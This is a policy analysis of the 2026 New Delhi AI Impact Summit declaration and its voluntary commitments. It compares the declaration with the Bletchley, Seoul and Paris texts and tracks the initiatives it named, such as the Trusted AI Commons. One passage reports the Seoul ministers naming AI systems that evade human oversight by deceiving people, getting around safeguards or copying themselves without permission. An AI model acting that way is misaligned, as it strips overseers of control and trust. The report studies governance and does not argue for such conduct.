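The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced on 19 February, are the summit's other main text on what AI companies should do. They fill a small part of the gap, but they are mainly about measuring the use of AI and making it work in more languages, although Nolan presented them as "a pair of safety commitments". Some summaries count four commitments, probably because Vaishnaw promised two and then read out the second in three versions, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

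Under the first commitment, companies are to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. The Asia Group says the deadline is the 2027 summit, so this pledge is easier to check than anything in the declaration. The data could help with one of the systemic risks, since governments want to know which jobs AI is changing.

Aggregated data would reveal much less about malicious use. Suppose a company analyses 100 million conversations and ten of them are attempts to design a pathogen. Those ten are 0.00001% of the total and would not appear in any table of common uses, but they are the ones a security agency would care about.

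The second commitment, to test systems across more languages and cultures, is more closely related to safety. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "massive step forward" because companies test mostly in English. The paper gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A company that only translates an English health test into an Indian language may never find out whether its model answers questions about tuberculosis correctly. A good local test could catch such errors before they hurt patients.

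Bhatia and colleagues also warn that the pledge could become a "box-checking exercise". According to Global Government Forum, the companies keep "flexibility" in how they evaluate. Each could therefore choose a test its model passes. Bhatia and colleagues want independent outsiders to run evaluations and companies to publish the results of their own.

The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of the G7. Brookings analyzed the scheme and found that its format makes companies' reports hard to compare and that it needs stronger checks on what they submit.

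Neither commitment deals with cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Companies addressed risk more directly two years earlier in Seoul, where they agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

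## How does it differ from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts?

The New Delhi Declaration is the first summit text without the words "risk" or "safety". At Bletchley in 2023, governments warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models, and in Seoul in 2024 they planned to work out when the risks of such a model become severe. Nearly all of this was gone from the Paris text of February 2025. The New Delhi text also drops human rights, the UN and the earlier summits. Its main subject is access to AI, although poorer countries had already obtained more specific wording on this in Seoul and Paris.

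### The five earlier texts

Britain convened the Bletchley summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the summit's outcome, which the UK government published as the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

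Seoul is more complicated, because governments there endorsed three texts. Australia's Department of Industry, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reproduces all of them:

- The Seoul Declaration came from the leaders of ten countries and the EU on 21 May 2024. It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals.
- The Seoul Statement of Intent is an annex to the Declaration, from the same leaders. It deals only with scientific cooperation on AI safety.
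- The Seoul Ministerial Statement came a day later from the ministers of 27 countries and the EU. It is the longest of the three and has by far the most detail on dangers.

A comparison can go wrong if it uses only one of the two Seoul texts. Singh and colleagues list India as a notable omission from Seoul, which is correct for the Declaration, but India did endorse the Ministerial Statement. China endorsed neither. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that China had endorsed the Bletchley text and would endorse the Paris one.

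The Paris statement is on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The comparison uses the New Delhi text on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs.

### What governments put in each text

The table gives the main wording on seven subjects. In the Seoul column, D stands for the Declaration, S for the Statement of Intent and M for the Ministerial Statement.

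| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Misuse and loss of control, with "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that "evade human oversight" (M) | "risks of AI to information integrity"; "market concentration" | "potential security aspects" |
| Who is responsible | Frontier developers, with "a particularly strong responsibility" | "organizations developing and deploying frontier AI" (D) | No one in particular | No one in particular, but "industry-led voluntary measures" |
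| Testing and science | A "network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" | "safety testing guidelines" (M); an "international network" for safety science (S) | "we note the voluntary commitments" of earlier summits | Shared "tools, benchmarks and best practices" |
| Access and development | "help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" | "bridging AI and digital divides" (M) | "assist developing countries in artificial intelligence capacity-building" | "affordability of and access to AI resources" |
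| Energy | "clean energy" as a use of AI | "low-power AI chips" (M) | An "observatory on the energy impact of AI" | "energy efficient AI systems" |
| Work | Employment, as a field where AI is in use | A workforce "upskilled and reskilled" (M) | Observatories on jobs; "social dialogue" | "guiding principles for reskilling" |
| Later process | Another meeting "in 2024" | The Paris summit (D, M) | The UN's "Global Dialogue on AI governance" and scientific panel | "continued cooperation" |

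Energy became more important from one summit to the next. At Bletchley, governments saw clean energy only as something AI could help with. The Paris statement claims that summit was the first to discuss AI and energy, although ministers in Seoul had already asked developers to consider their energy use.

The wording on work broadened from Seoul to Paris, then narrowed in New Delhi. Ministers in Seoul wanted AI to reduce the burden on employees "while protecting rights and safety". The Paris statement mentions working conditions and social dialogue (talks between employers, workers and governments). Of the work-related topics, the New Delhi Declaration kept only skills.

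Unlike the Paris text, the New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance or its independent scientific panel (last row of the table). Participants in Paris had reaffirmed their commitment to start both. By February 2026 the UN had created them, and the first Dialogue was due in Geneva that July. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, calls the omission "particularly striking" and warns that the summits and the UN could develop in isolation from each other. The preamble's general promise to complement existing initiatives covers the UN only as one forum among many.

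### Counting words

The next table covers the body of each text, without titles, headings or lists of endorsers. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based". "Safety" does not include "safe", and "inclusive" does not include "inclusivity".

| Text | Length | Risk | Safety | Inclusive | Voluntary | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1,135 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Seoul Declaration | 682 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
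| Seoul Statement of Intent | 431 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 1,771 | 22 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Paris statement | 796 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

Because the texts differ so much in length, rates are fairer than totals. "Safety" appears about 11 times per thousand words in the Bletchley Declaration, 12 in the Seoul Declaration, 11 in the Ministerial Statement and 5 in the Paris statement. It does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. "Risk" fell faster, from 16 times per thousand words in the Bletchley Declaration and 12 in the Ministerial Statement to about 1 in the Paris statement.

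Other people's counts differ, sometimes by a lot. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, put the Paris statement at 799 words, close to the count used here. Singh and colleagues found 15 references to AI safety at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Their figures for Bletchley and Paris match the combined count of "safe" and "safety". Abraham has 82 for Bletchley and 38 for Seoul, far more than the declarations contain, probably because he counted words across several outcome documents. He also found no word beginning with "open" in the New Delhi text, although one of its sentences starts with "Open-source AI applications". The counts all show the same trend, but none should be given much weight alone.

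The New Delhi text uses "development" eleven times and the Bletchley text five, but the difference is weak evidence of a greater focus on poorer countries. Only one of the New Delhi uses, "economic and social development", clearly refers to the progress of a society. Most of the others are in phrases such as "workforce development" and "research and development". Four of the five Bletchley uses are about economic development, including "the development gap".

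The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, mostly to describe outside projects. The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts were just as non-binding, so the word does not mark a difference in legal force.

A word count also cannot show whether governments are promising something or looking back. The Paris statement uses "safety" four times, but never in a promise. The word appears in the name of the Bletchley summit, in praise for what the earlier summits achieved, in a list of subjects for "global reflection", and in a sentence on the benefits of "Trust and Safety".

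### The danger from frontier AI

The Bletchley Declaration explains most fully why governments were worried. They warned that a frontier model could cause disaster if people misused it on purpose, or if developers failed to control it because its behaviour did not match what humans intended. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They added that the models' abilities were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

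Governments' promises to act were milder than the warning. They resolved to cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act", and "as appropriate" lets each government decide whether to act at all. But they said that companies building unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. They used the verb "resolve" twice in direct relation to frontier AI, once for this cooperation and once for supporting a research network.

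The Seoul leaders' Declaration has little on specific dangers, but the Ministerial Statement issued the following day names two abilities that could make a model's risks severe. One is giving meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission.

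The ministers planned to identify thresholds for such risks. A threshold is a level set in advance, so that a test result has a known consequence. Suppose a dangerous laboratory procedure has ten steps, and untrained volunteers can complete two of them on their own. A government might tolerate it if they complete three with a model's help, but if they complete nine, it might want the company to add safeguards before releasing the model. Unless the government sets the number beforehand, the company can always argue after the test that its result is acceptable.

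The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, nine months later. They called this only an "ambition", but setting a date let anyone check in Paris whether they had succeeded. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing frontier AI, described thresholds as a key next step for the summits.

In Seoul, companies made a parallel promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They would set their own risk thresholds and would not develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty companies that had joined by then had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. Governments therefore had specific commitments to follow up in Paris.

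They did not follow it up in the statement, which contains no thresholds or proposals for them and does not mention frontier AI. The regulatory news service MLex reported that an early draft included a commitment to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the companies' promises. In the final version, participants only "note" those promises. MLex also reported that the text dropped the work of the network of safety institutes, which governments had set up to test advanced models.

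According to an analysis on the eTrade for all website, "noted" falls just short of ignoring the commitments. That may be slightly harsh, since participants also "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Still, it is odd that they praised the summits but only acknowledged what they had produced.

The Paris text still covered some harms, but different ones. Participants promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. They also wanted to avoid market concentration and protect consumers. The eTrade for all analysis describes this change favourably, as a move from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones. That description doesn't fit every risk the Paris text dropped, since cyberattacks were already a real problem in 2025.

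The New Delhi text leaves out even information integrity and market concentration, but one phrase from Bletchley seems to have survived. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The resemblance may be accidental, but diplomats often reuse old sentences. If they did so here, they changed "risks" to "security aspects" and "especially urgent" to "remains important", and dropped the part about addressing the risks.

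The texts also differ in what they say about the AI lifecycle. At Bletchley, governments wanted developers and others to consider safety "across the AI lifecycle", and ministers in Seoul wrote of a "pressing need" to consider safety and security throughout it. The New Delhi text refers to policy frameworks that promote "the public interest" throughout the lifecycle.

The scientific work on these dangers continued outside the declarations. In Seoul, ministers had resolved to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was the latest result. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions these reports. Governments were still paying for the science, but their joint text no longer stated why they needed it. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes from the discussions in New Delhi that safety has persisted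 as a practical problem of testing and standards, which seems right for the summit as a whole.

### Access for poorer countries

The Bletchley Declaration covers access in one paragraph near the middle. In it, governments noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide", the gap between people with and without good access to digital technology. They welcomed policies that "could help" developing countries build AI capacity, but did not say whose policies these should be.

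The Seoul Ministerial Statement went much further. Its endorsers recognised that "the benefits of AI should be shared equitably" and committed to promoting AI education. They saw a need for more joint research and training, "including with developing countries to enhance their capabilities in AI design, development and utilization". So almost two years before New Delhi, governments had accepted that poorer countries should be able to build AI. The ministers also committed to easier access to AI resources, but for small companies, universities and individuals rather than whole countries.

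France made access a central subject. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had called for three initiatives in the recommendations of a French national commission, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*:

- a €500 million international fund for AI in the public interest
- a "1% AI" solidarity scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries
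- a World AI Organization to set binding standards

The Paris statement mentions no World AI Organization, solidarity scheme or sum of money. It mentions a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which some participants had launched to support projects in areas including data, compute and financing. Participants also stressed the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and assisting developing countries.

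The New Delhi declaration puts access first among its seven parts and makes it the purpose of most of the others. The clearest gain in wording is "affordability", which appears in none of the earlier texts. The word matters because a service can be available everywhere and still cost more than a hospital or small firm can pay. DFRLab credits the summit with letting countries from Africa, Latin America and Asia shape the tone of the debate, "if not yet the substance".

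The New Delhi Declaration also drops wording meant to help poorer countries. Between them, the earlier texts had mentioned developing countries, the digital divide, and support for data, compute and financing, and none of these appear in the New Delhi text. Its phrase "all countries" is friendlier in tone, but it covers rich countries as well as poor ones.

Kenya and Germany both endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, as well as the Seoul Ministerial Statement. A Kenyan official seeking German money to train engineers would do best to quote the Seoul sentence on working with developing countries. For help with computing costs, the official could cite the Paris statement, whose platform covers compute and financing. The New Delhi text would be most useful in an argument about price. An official seeking help from the United States would have less choice, because New Delhi is the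 only one of these texts that the country has endorsed since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### What had already changed before New Delhi

Some of the differences between the Bletchley and New Delhi texts arose before India's summit, so they can't all be attributed to India. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) correctly observes that the New Delhi Declaration omits frontier AI "in contrast to the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul". It titles this point "continued official shift", which suggests that the shift had already begun. The next table shows the last text in which each element appeared.

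| Last text | Elements that later texts do not contain |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Catastrophic harm |
| Seoul texts | Severe-risk thresholds; frontier AI; the special responsibility of its developers; biological weapons; the network of safety institutes |
| Paris statement | The words "safe" and "safety"; human rights; transparency; market concentration; developing countries; UN processes; praise for earlier summits |

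The Paris text dropped almost everything specific to the most capable models. The New Delhi text then dropped the more general language that remained, much of it about rights and international institutions. It is also the first in the series not to mention an earlier summit, so someone reading it alone would not learn that governments had discussed AI's dangers together.

### Did the hosts change the subject?

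Hosts clearly have strong influence over the texts, each of which resembles its host's programme. Britain wanted to discuss frontier AI. France organised its summit around public goods, jobs, culture, trust and global governance, and all of these except culture have a visible place in the Paris statement. India turned its seven Chakras into the declaration's seven headings. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote before the New Delhi summit that a summit's successes and failures depend on the host's commitment, resources and priorities.

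India had made its priorities public before the summit. Ray quotes a September 2025 speech in which S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, called AI probably the last chance for countries of the Global South to grow rich "before they grow old". A government with that view would naturally want a declaration about access and growth.

India had already accepted texts that discussed AI's risks, so it does not follow that it wanted a declaration without them. In July 2024, nineteen months before the summit, it hosted ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that France and Canada had launched, in New Delhi. The declaration from that meeting (GPAI, 2024) covers development but also acknowledges "emerging risks and challenges posed by AI systems, particularly advanced AI systems" and mentions safety, security and malicious uses. India had also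 endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

The comparison is imperfect because the partnership was a smaller group and Joe Biden was still president of the United States, but it shows that an Indian text about development can include a sentence on risk. The host's priorities explain what the New Delhi Declaration added much better than what it dropped.

### Did a wider membership weaken the text?

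The number of endorsers grew from 29 at Bletchley to 92 on the current New Delhi list. To get so many governments to sign, a host may have to delete anything that one of them dislikes. Many of the newcomers also had concerns other than safety. Brookings links the shift from safety to the spread of AI with "the desire of much of the world to get in on AI" and the fear of exclusion.

Seoul offers rough evidence that having more endorsers doesn't necessarily weaken a text's language on danger. Two groups endorsed separate texts there on consecutive days. The smaller group consisted of ten mostly rich countries and the EU. The larger group, which endorsed the ministers' text, had 27 countries and the EU, and included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Only the ministers' text mentions biological weapons, deception and severe-risk thresholds, and "risk" appears in it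 twice as often per thousand words.

The test is limited because ministers usually go into more detail than leaders, 28 endorsers are far fewer than 92, and China was absent from both groups. But China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, so its presence alone would not explain why such words disappeared. Seoul still counts against the idea that developing countries will not endorse a text about AI's dangers.

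A wider agenda may also attract more members. Before the Paris summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* predicted that France's broader programme would bring "emerging AI powers like India to the table" but warned that it could dilute the focus on safety. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) saw the same trade-off in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* and proposed splitting the summits into two tracks, one for a small group of countries and companies to deal with the governance of advanced AI and one for a larger group to discuss its use in the public interest. Governments did not adopt this plan, so a single short text had to serve all participants in New Delhi.

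The order of events in New Delhi fits this reading. The wording was almost final by 10 February 2026, and India was still collecting endorsers on the 20th, so late joiners did not cause the omissions. India might have kept the text mild to attract them, but that would have been its own choice, not a demand from the wider membership.

### Did American policy change the words?

The Trump administration wanted this kind of shift. At the Paris summit, Vice President J.D. Vance criticised the focus on safety. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The news site MeriTalk judged the New Delhi framing consistent with the administration's positions.

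The dates don't support the claim that Vance's speech changed the Paris text. France had chosen its broad agenda in 2024, before the American election. In *Leaked*, the newsletter Transformer published a draft of 30 January 2025 that already "barely mentions AI risks". On 4 February, Hersey's *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (2025) reported further cuts to the language on human rights, job protection and the environment. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that the EU's member governments received the text for adoption on 7 February, four days before Vance spoke.

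France may still have adjusted the text to suit the new US administration, which had been in office for ten days when the leaked draft was written. If so, it failed, because the United States did not endorse the statement. If France had been cutting mainly to please Washington, it probably would not have kept the references to gender equality and the UN's Global Dialogue or the warning about market concentration.

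The case is much stronger for New Delhi. The Trump administration opposed several things that are in the Paris statement but not in the New Delhi declaration. Dawn reported that Kratsios said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and the declaration contains neither the word "governance" nor the UN processes. The analysis on eTrade for all had suggested that the Paris statement's emphasis on the public good and the UN deterred the Americans. The EU is unlikely to have pushed for removing the UN processes, since it had worried that India's new structures would compete with the UN.

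American policy is a less convincing explanation for the loss of "safe". Brookings points out that the administration's April 2025 guidance to federal agencies prioritizes AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". The United States could presumably have endorsed a word it still used at home. India had no obvious reason to drop the word either, since its own working group kept it. The texts alone do not show who changed the heading.

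## What are the initiatives it names, and what has become of them?

By June 2026, the Global AI Impact Commons, one of the initiatives the declaration names, had a working website with examples of AI in use. The Trusted AI Commons, a planned library of tools for testing AI systems, had not launched and lacked the money to develop anything itself. Most of the other initiatives were texts that some governments had endorsed, and there was little public evidence of what those governments had done with them.

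### A second layer of endorsement

A government that endorses the declaration does not automatically endorse or join any of these initiatives. Several are separate documents, each with its own endorsers, and IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists them alongside the declaration.

These groups are much smaller than the 92 that endorsed the declaration. *From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026), an article in the Hindu nationalist weekly Organiser, gives figures for four of the documents, and CPPR for another two. The working groups that prepared the documents each had an Indian chair and one or two partner countries, which Abraham lists. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, discussed its results in an interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026).

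| Document | Reported endorsers | Source of the figure | India's partners in the working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 22 countries, or 25 countries and organisations | Kulkarni and CPPR for 22; Singh and colleagues for 25 | Egypt, Kenya |
| Framework for the Trusted AI Commons | 22 countries and UNICEF | CPPR | Brazil, Japan |
| Guidance Note on AI Governance | 22 countries | Kulkarni; Singh and Ravindran | Brazil, Japan |
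| Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | 20 countries and UNICEF | CPPR | Nigeria, Switzerland |
| Principles for skilling and reskilling | 24, which Kulkarni says includes organisations | Kulkarni; CPPR | Philippines, Rwanda |
| Principles on resilient AI | 22 countries | Kulkarni | France |

The two figures for the charter are compatible if three organisations endorsed it along with 22 countries, or if more governments joined later. The same 22 countries may have backed both the framework and the guidance note, since one working group wrote both and the declaration treats the note as part of the Trusted AI Commons. Alternatively, a writer may have mistakenly attached one document's figure to the other.

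CPPR names seven of the 22 countries behind the Trusted AI Commons: Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and Britain. It adds that the United States was not among the 22. So the United States endorsed the declaration, which recognises the Commons, but did not endorse the Commons itself.

Nigeria and UNICEF both endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, according to CPPR, but neither is on the list of the declaration's endorsers on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs. Of India's thirteen partner countries in the working groups, only Nigeria is missing from the list. It had helped to lead the preparations on inclusion, so its absence is poor evidence of a lack of interest in the summit's work.

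### What the Trusted AI Commons is for

The project began as the "AI Safety Commons". CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, the programme for an event at IIT Madras on 11 December 2025, lists a keynote with that title by Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons. MLCommons maintains shared tests for AI models and is funded by AI companies. The organisers were then still asking whether there was a "need and interest" in a repository for AI safety. About ten weeks later, the project had become a framework with a new name and the backing of 22 countries.

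According to CPPR, the framework starts from the problem that many governments lack the tools, technical support and institutions to put responsible AI principles into practice, even though governments broadly agree on those principles. The Commons is supposed to offer these governments evaluation tools, benchmarks, methods for reducing bias, instruments for auditing AI systems, and guides to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

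Suppose Nigeria's health ministry wants to buy a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Hausa. With a suitable benchmark from the Commons, the ministry could ask each supplier's chatbot several hundred medical questions and compare the answers with ones that doctors had approved. It could then use a red-teaming guide to test whether a patient could persuade the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. Today, the ministry would probably have to pay someone to write the benchmark and the guide, or rely on the suppliers' own tests.

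The ministry would still need staff who can run the tests and interpret the results. A library does not provide them, so the Commons addresses the shortage of tools better than the shortage of technical support and institutions. Developers can also train their models on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises the scores without making the chatbot any safer. The ministry would therefore be wise to add some secret questions of its own.

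### Who runs it and who pays

CPPR describes the Commons as a "federated" repository. In such a repository, contributors usually keep control of their own material, and a shared catalogue helps users find it. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. Volunteers would contribute the resources. Countries could use and adapt what they wanted without having to adopt common regulations.

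According to the declaration, "all can access" the platform, so a country apparently does not have to endorse the framework to use it. Endorsement is therefore mainly a sign of political support, although it might also bring influence over the steering group. For the same reason, the absence of the United States should do little to keep American tools out. Ravindran said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA had been happy to support such an effort. His working group, however, included only countries and international organisations.

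Money is the bigger problem. Ravindran said in the interview, published on 19 June 2026, that the Commons had not received enough funding to do development work. For now, it would collect other people's tools and make them easier to find. He hoped that once people saw its value, researchers and funders would start to fill the gaps it revealed.

That could work for popular subjects, but the gaps are likely to be largest where there is the least money. Even if a catalogue shows that nobody has written a medical benchmark in a particular language, somebody still has to pay doctors and speakers of that language to write one.

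### What existed by June 2026

Four months after the summit, the Trusted AI Commons was still not open. Ravindran said that his team had begun to gather resources, that as far as he knew India would host the platform, and that an announcement would come "soon". He said it was early days and the organisers were still recovering from the summit.

International organisations had already started to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons. At the summit, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March. Its partners included Mozilla, the French AI company Mistral and Britain's AI Security Institute. The organisers promised to feature selected tools in the OECD's catalogue and said submissions would help to shape the Commons. The OECD's (2026) summary of the Global Partnership on AI's 2026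 council meeting also lists contributing to the Commons among the partnership's key projects.

The OECD's help is valuable, but the OECD already has its own catalogue. Ravindran justified a second one by saying that the OECD's work is broader and does not focus specifically on the Global South. He also said the OECD has agreed to highlight the Commons' resources in its own repositories. A ministry would gain little from a new site that mainly lists the same tools, so the Commons will add most if it finds or commissions tools the OECD lacks, such as tests in neglected languages or methods that work with little data.

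### The guidance note

The Guidance Note on AI Governance is a finished document. Ravindran described it as a list of the issues that a national AI policy should cover, without instructions on how to settle them, so a country could not simply adopt it as its policy.

The working group based its first draft partly on principles from India's AI governance guidelines, which a committee under Ravindran had written. The note covers regulation and what Ravindran called "enablement", which includes training people and providing computing power so that a country has some AI to govern. It also takes ideas about the wider system of oversight from the Indian guidelines, which combine technical safeguards with self-regulation, voluntary commitments and ways of reporting incidents.

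The 22 governments that supported the note went further than the declaration, but Ravindran said almost none of them would have supported it if the group had made it prescriptive. He also thought detailed global rules would not work, because countries have different concerns.

The note could still help a small ministry starting from nothing. An official drafting a policy could use it to spot gaps in the draft, such as a chapter on research grants but nothing on reporting accidents. Ravindran suggested treating the Indian guidelines as one example of how a country might turn the general advice into national policy.

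### What the Global AI Impact Commons provides

The names of the two commons are easy to mix up. The Trusted AI Commons is for tools that test AI systems, while the Global AI Impact Commons is for accounts of AI systems that people have already used. Shortly before the summit, Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission, spoke of an "AI commons" that would hold use cases from key sectors. Basu (2026) follows this quote with the declaration's description of the Trusted AI Commons, but Singh's words fit the Global AI Impact Commons much better.

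The Global AI Impact Commons came from the working group on economic growth and social good, in which India partnered with Indonesia and the Netherlands. It opened with more than 80 stories from over 30 countries. Each entry follows a standard format that, according to Singh and colleagues, covers the project's results, partners and measures of impact, and the technology, money and staff another country would need to repeat it.

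One example is Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. The entry attributes its success partly to needing few resources and partly to the common law tradition that India and many African countries inherited from Britain. Courts in Africa are now piloting it. An official in Kenya could reasonably conclude that the system is worth a closer look, while an official in Senegal, where the law has French roots, would know to ask first how much it depends on common law procedure.

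This is more useful than a press release saying that AI has sped up the courts, because officials often hear about successful pilots but not about what they cost or why they worked. Singh and colleagues write that many good projects remain in "pilot purgatory", where a trial succeeds but nobody extends it to the wider population. The Commons is supposed to help by recording how other projects got past that stage.

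Nothing suggests that a government must join the Commons to use it. Ravindran said its team was working with philanthropic funders that support projects in the Global South, but he gave no amounts. According to Kulkarni, the summit also produced six printed or digital casebooks with over 170 deployed AI projects in fields such as health and farming. The website can improve on the casebooks only if someone keeps it up to date.

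### Can the Global AI Impact Commons work?

Singh and colleagues think it can, but only under conditions that the Commons did not yet meet. They expect maintenance to be the main difficulty, because someone has to verify new submissions, update old entries and keep the categories in step with the technology. They argue that this requires a permanent institution and stable funding, and that without them the site could become an unreliable archive.

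Outdated entries can mislead officials who rely on them. Suppose an entry from February 2026 reports that a farming chatbot costs two cents per question. If the supplier doubles its price in the autumn and nobody updates the entry, a ministry planning for ten million questions will budget $200,000 for a bill of $400,000. An outdated entry for an abandoned project would be worse, because officials could spend months trying to copy something its own users had given up.

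Singh and colleagues also want the Commons to include failures, such as projects that missed their goals, harmed users or shut down. This is probably their most important suggestion. If ten countries try the same AI tutor and only two see better exam results, a reader who finds just those two stories in the Commons will think the tool worked every time. A few honest accounts from the other eight would correct that impression.

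Failures are harder to collect, because companies and ministers have little reason to publicize them. The Commons might have to pay independent researchers to write them up or let contributors remain anonymous. Singh and colleagues do not discuss how to collect them.

They are more generous about the successes, describing the entries as "proof of impact" and saying the shared format gives countries a common vocabulary for comparing projects. A common format does help, but two entries can both report a 20% improvement in learning and still not be comparable if one school used its own quiz and the other a national exam. A government making an expensive purchase would also need an independent evaluation.

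Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, argue that a commons requires more than a repository. They believe the people who build and use a shared resource must also have a say in how it develops and receive some of the value. They fear that small countries will build open datasets and software in good faith and that large AI companies will then take them for free. Their suggested remedies include licences that require companies to contribute money or infrastructure in return.

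Their concern matters less for a story about a court system than for a dataset that volunteers have spent years building. The Global AI Impact Commons aims to provide access to both, so its terms for sharing data and software will matter more than the stories. The Trusted AI Commons has a more developed governance plan, since its framework provides for a secretariat and a steering group. Singh and colleagues think a permanent structure for the Global AI Impact Commons still has to be created.

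### The network for scientists

IndiaAI's *Science Working Group* says that India, Canada and Singapore led the working group behind the International Network of AI for Science Institutions. It describes unequal access to computing power, scattered data and uneven research capacity as the main obstacles.

*Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), gives the clearest description of the network. The network is to be virtual, with a digital platform where universities and companies can share methods and examples and find research partners. The ministry also expects it to help members pool resources and find funding. The factsheet lists no members, application process or dedicated funding.

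The network's value depends heavily on the pooling. For example, a laboratory in Rwanda that wants to use AI to predict crop disease could use the platform to meet a Canadian team with a suitable model and learn how to prepare its data. But if training the model takes a thousand hours on processors that the laboratory doesn't have, the introduction will help only if the Canadian team or somebody else lets the laboratory use theirs.

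At the summit, governments endorsed the network's creation, according to MDDI. In June, Ravindran still called it "proposed" and said people would have to see how it took shape. He was not in charge of it, so his wording may have been loose, but it suggests the network was not yet prominent even among the people who had worked on the summit.

### The platform for social empowerment

The declaration's section on social empowerment mentions a platform without naming it. This is most likely the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which IndiaAI lists among the summit's outcomes. The working group on inclusion covered the same subject, and no other title on IndiaAI's list fits as well.

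CPPR counts 20 countries and UNICEF as endorsers of the Alliance, the fewest of any group with a known number. Kulkarni calls it an "institutional anchor" for social inclusion, which is generous given that it has no publicly described staff, budget or programme of meetings. NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an Indian government agency's official account of the summit's results released on 27 March, does not mention the Alliance. The release covers only a selection of outcomes, so this is weak evidence that the Alliance was inactive, but there is no clear sign that it was running.

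### The charter

According to NeGD, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to computing resources, datasets and AI models. This list is more specific than the declaration's wording, which is only "AI resources". The charter also promotes affordable access and support for local innovation, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

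Public descriptions of the charter do not mention a fund, an office or a schedule of meetings, so a government short of processors would still have to negotiate with a supplier or another government. It would best use the charter by approaching the charter's other endorsers first, since they have at least accepted the aim in more detail than those that endorsed only the declaration.

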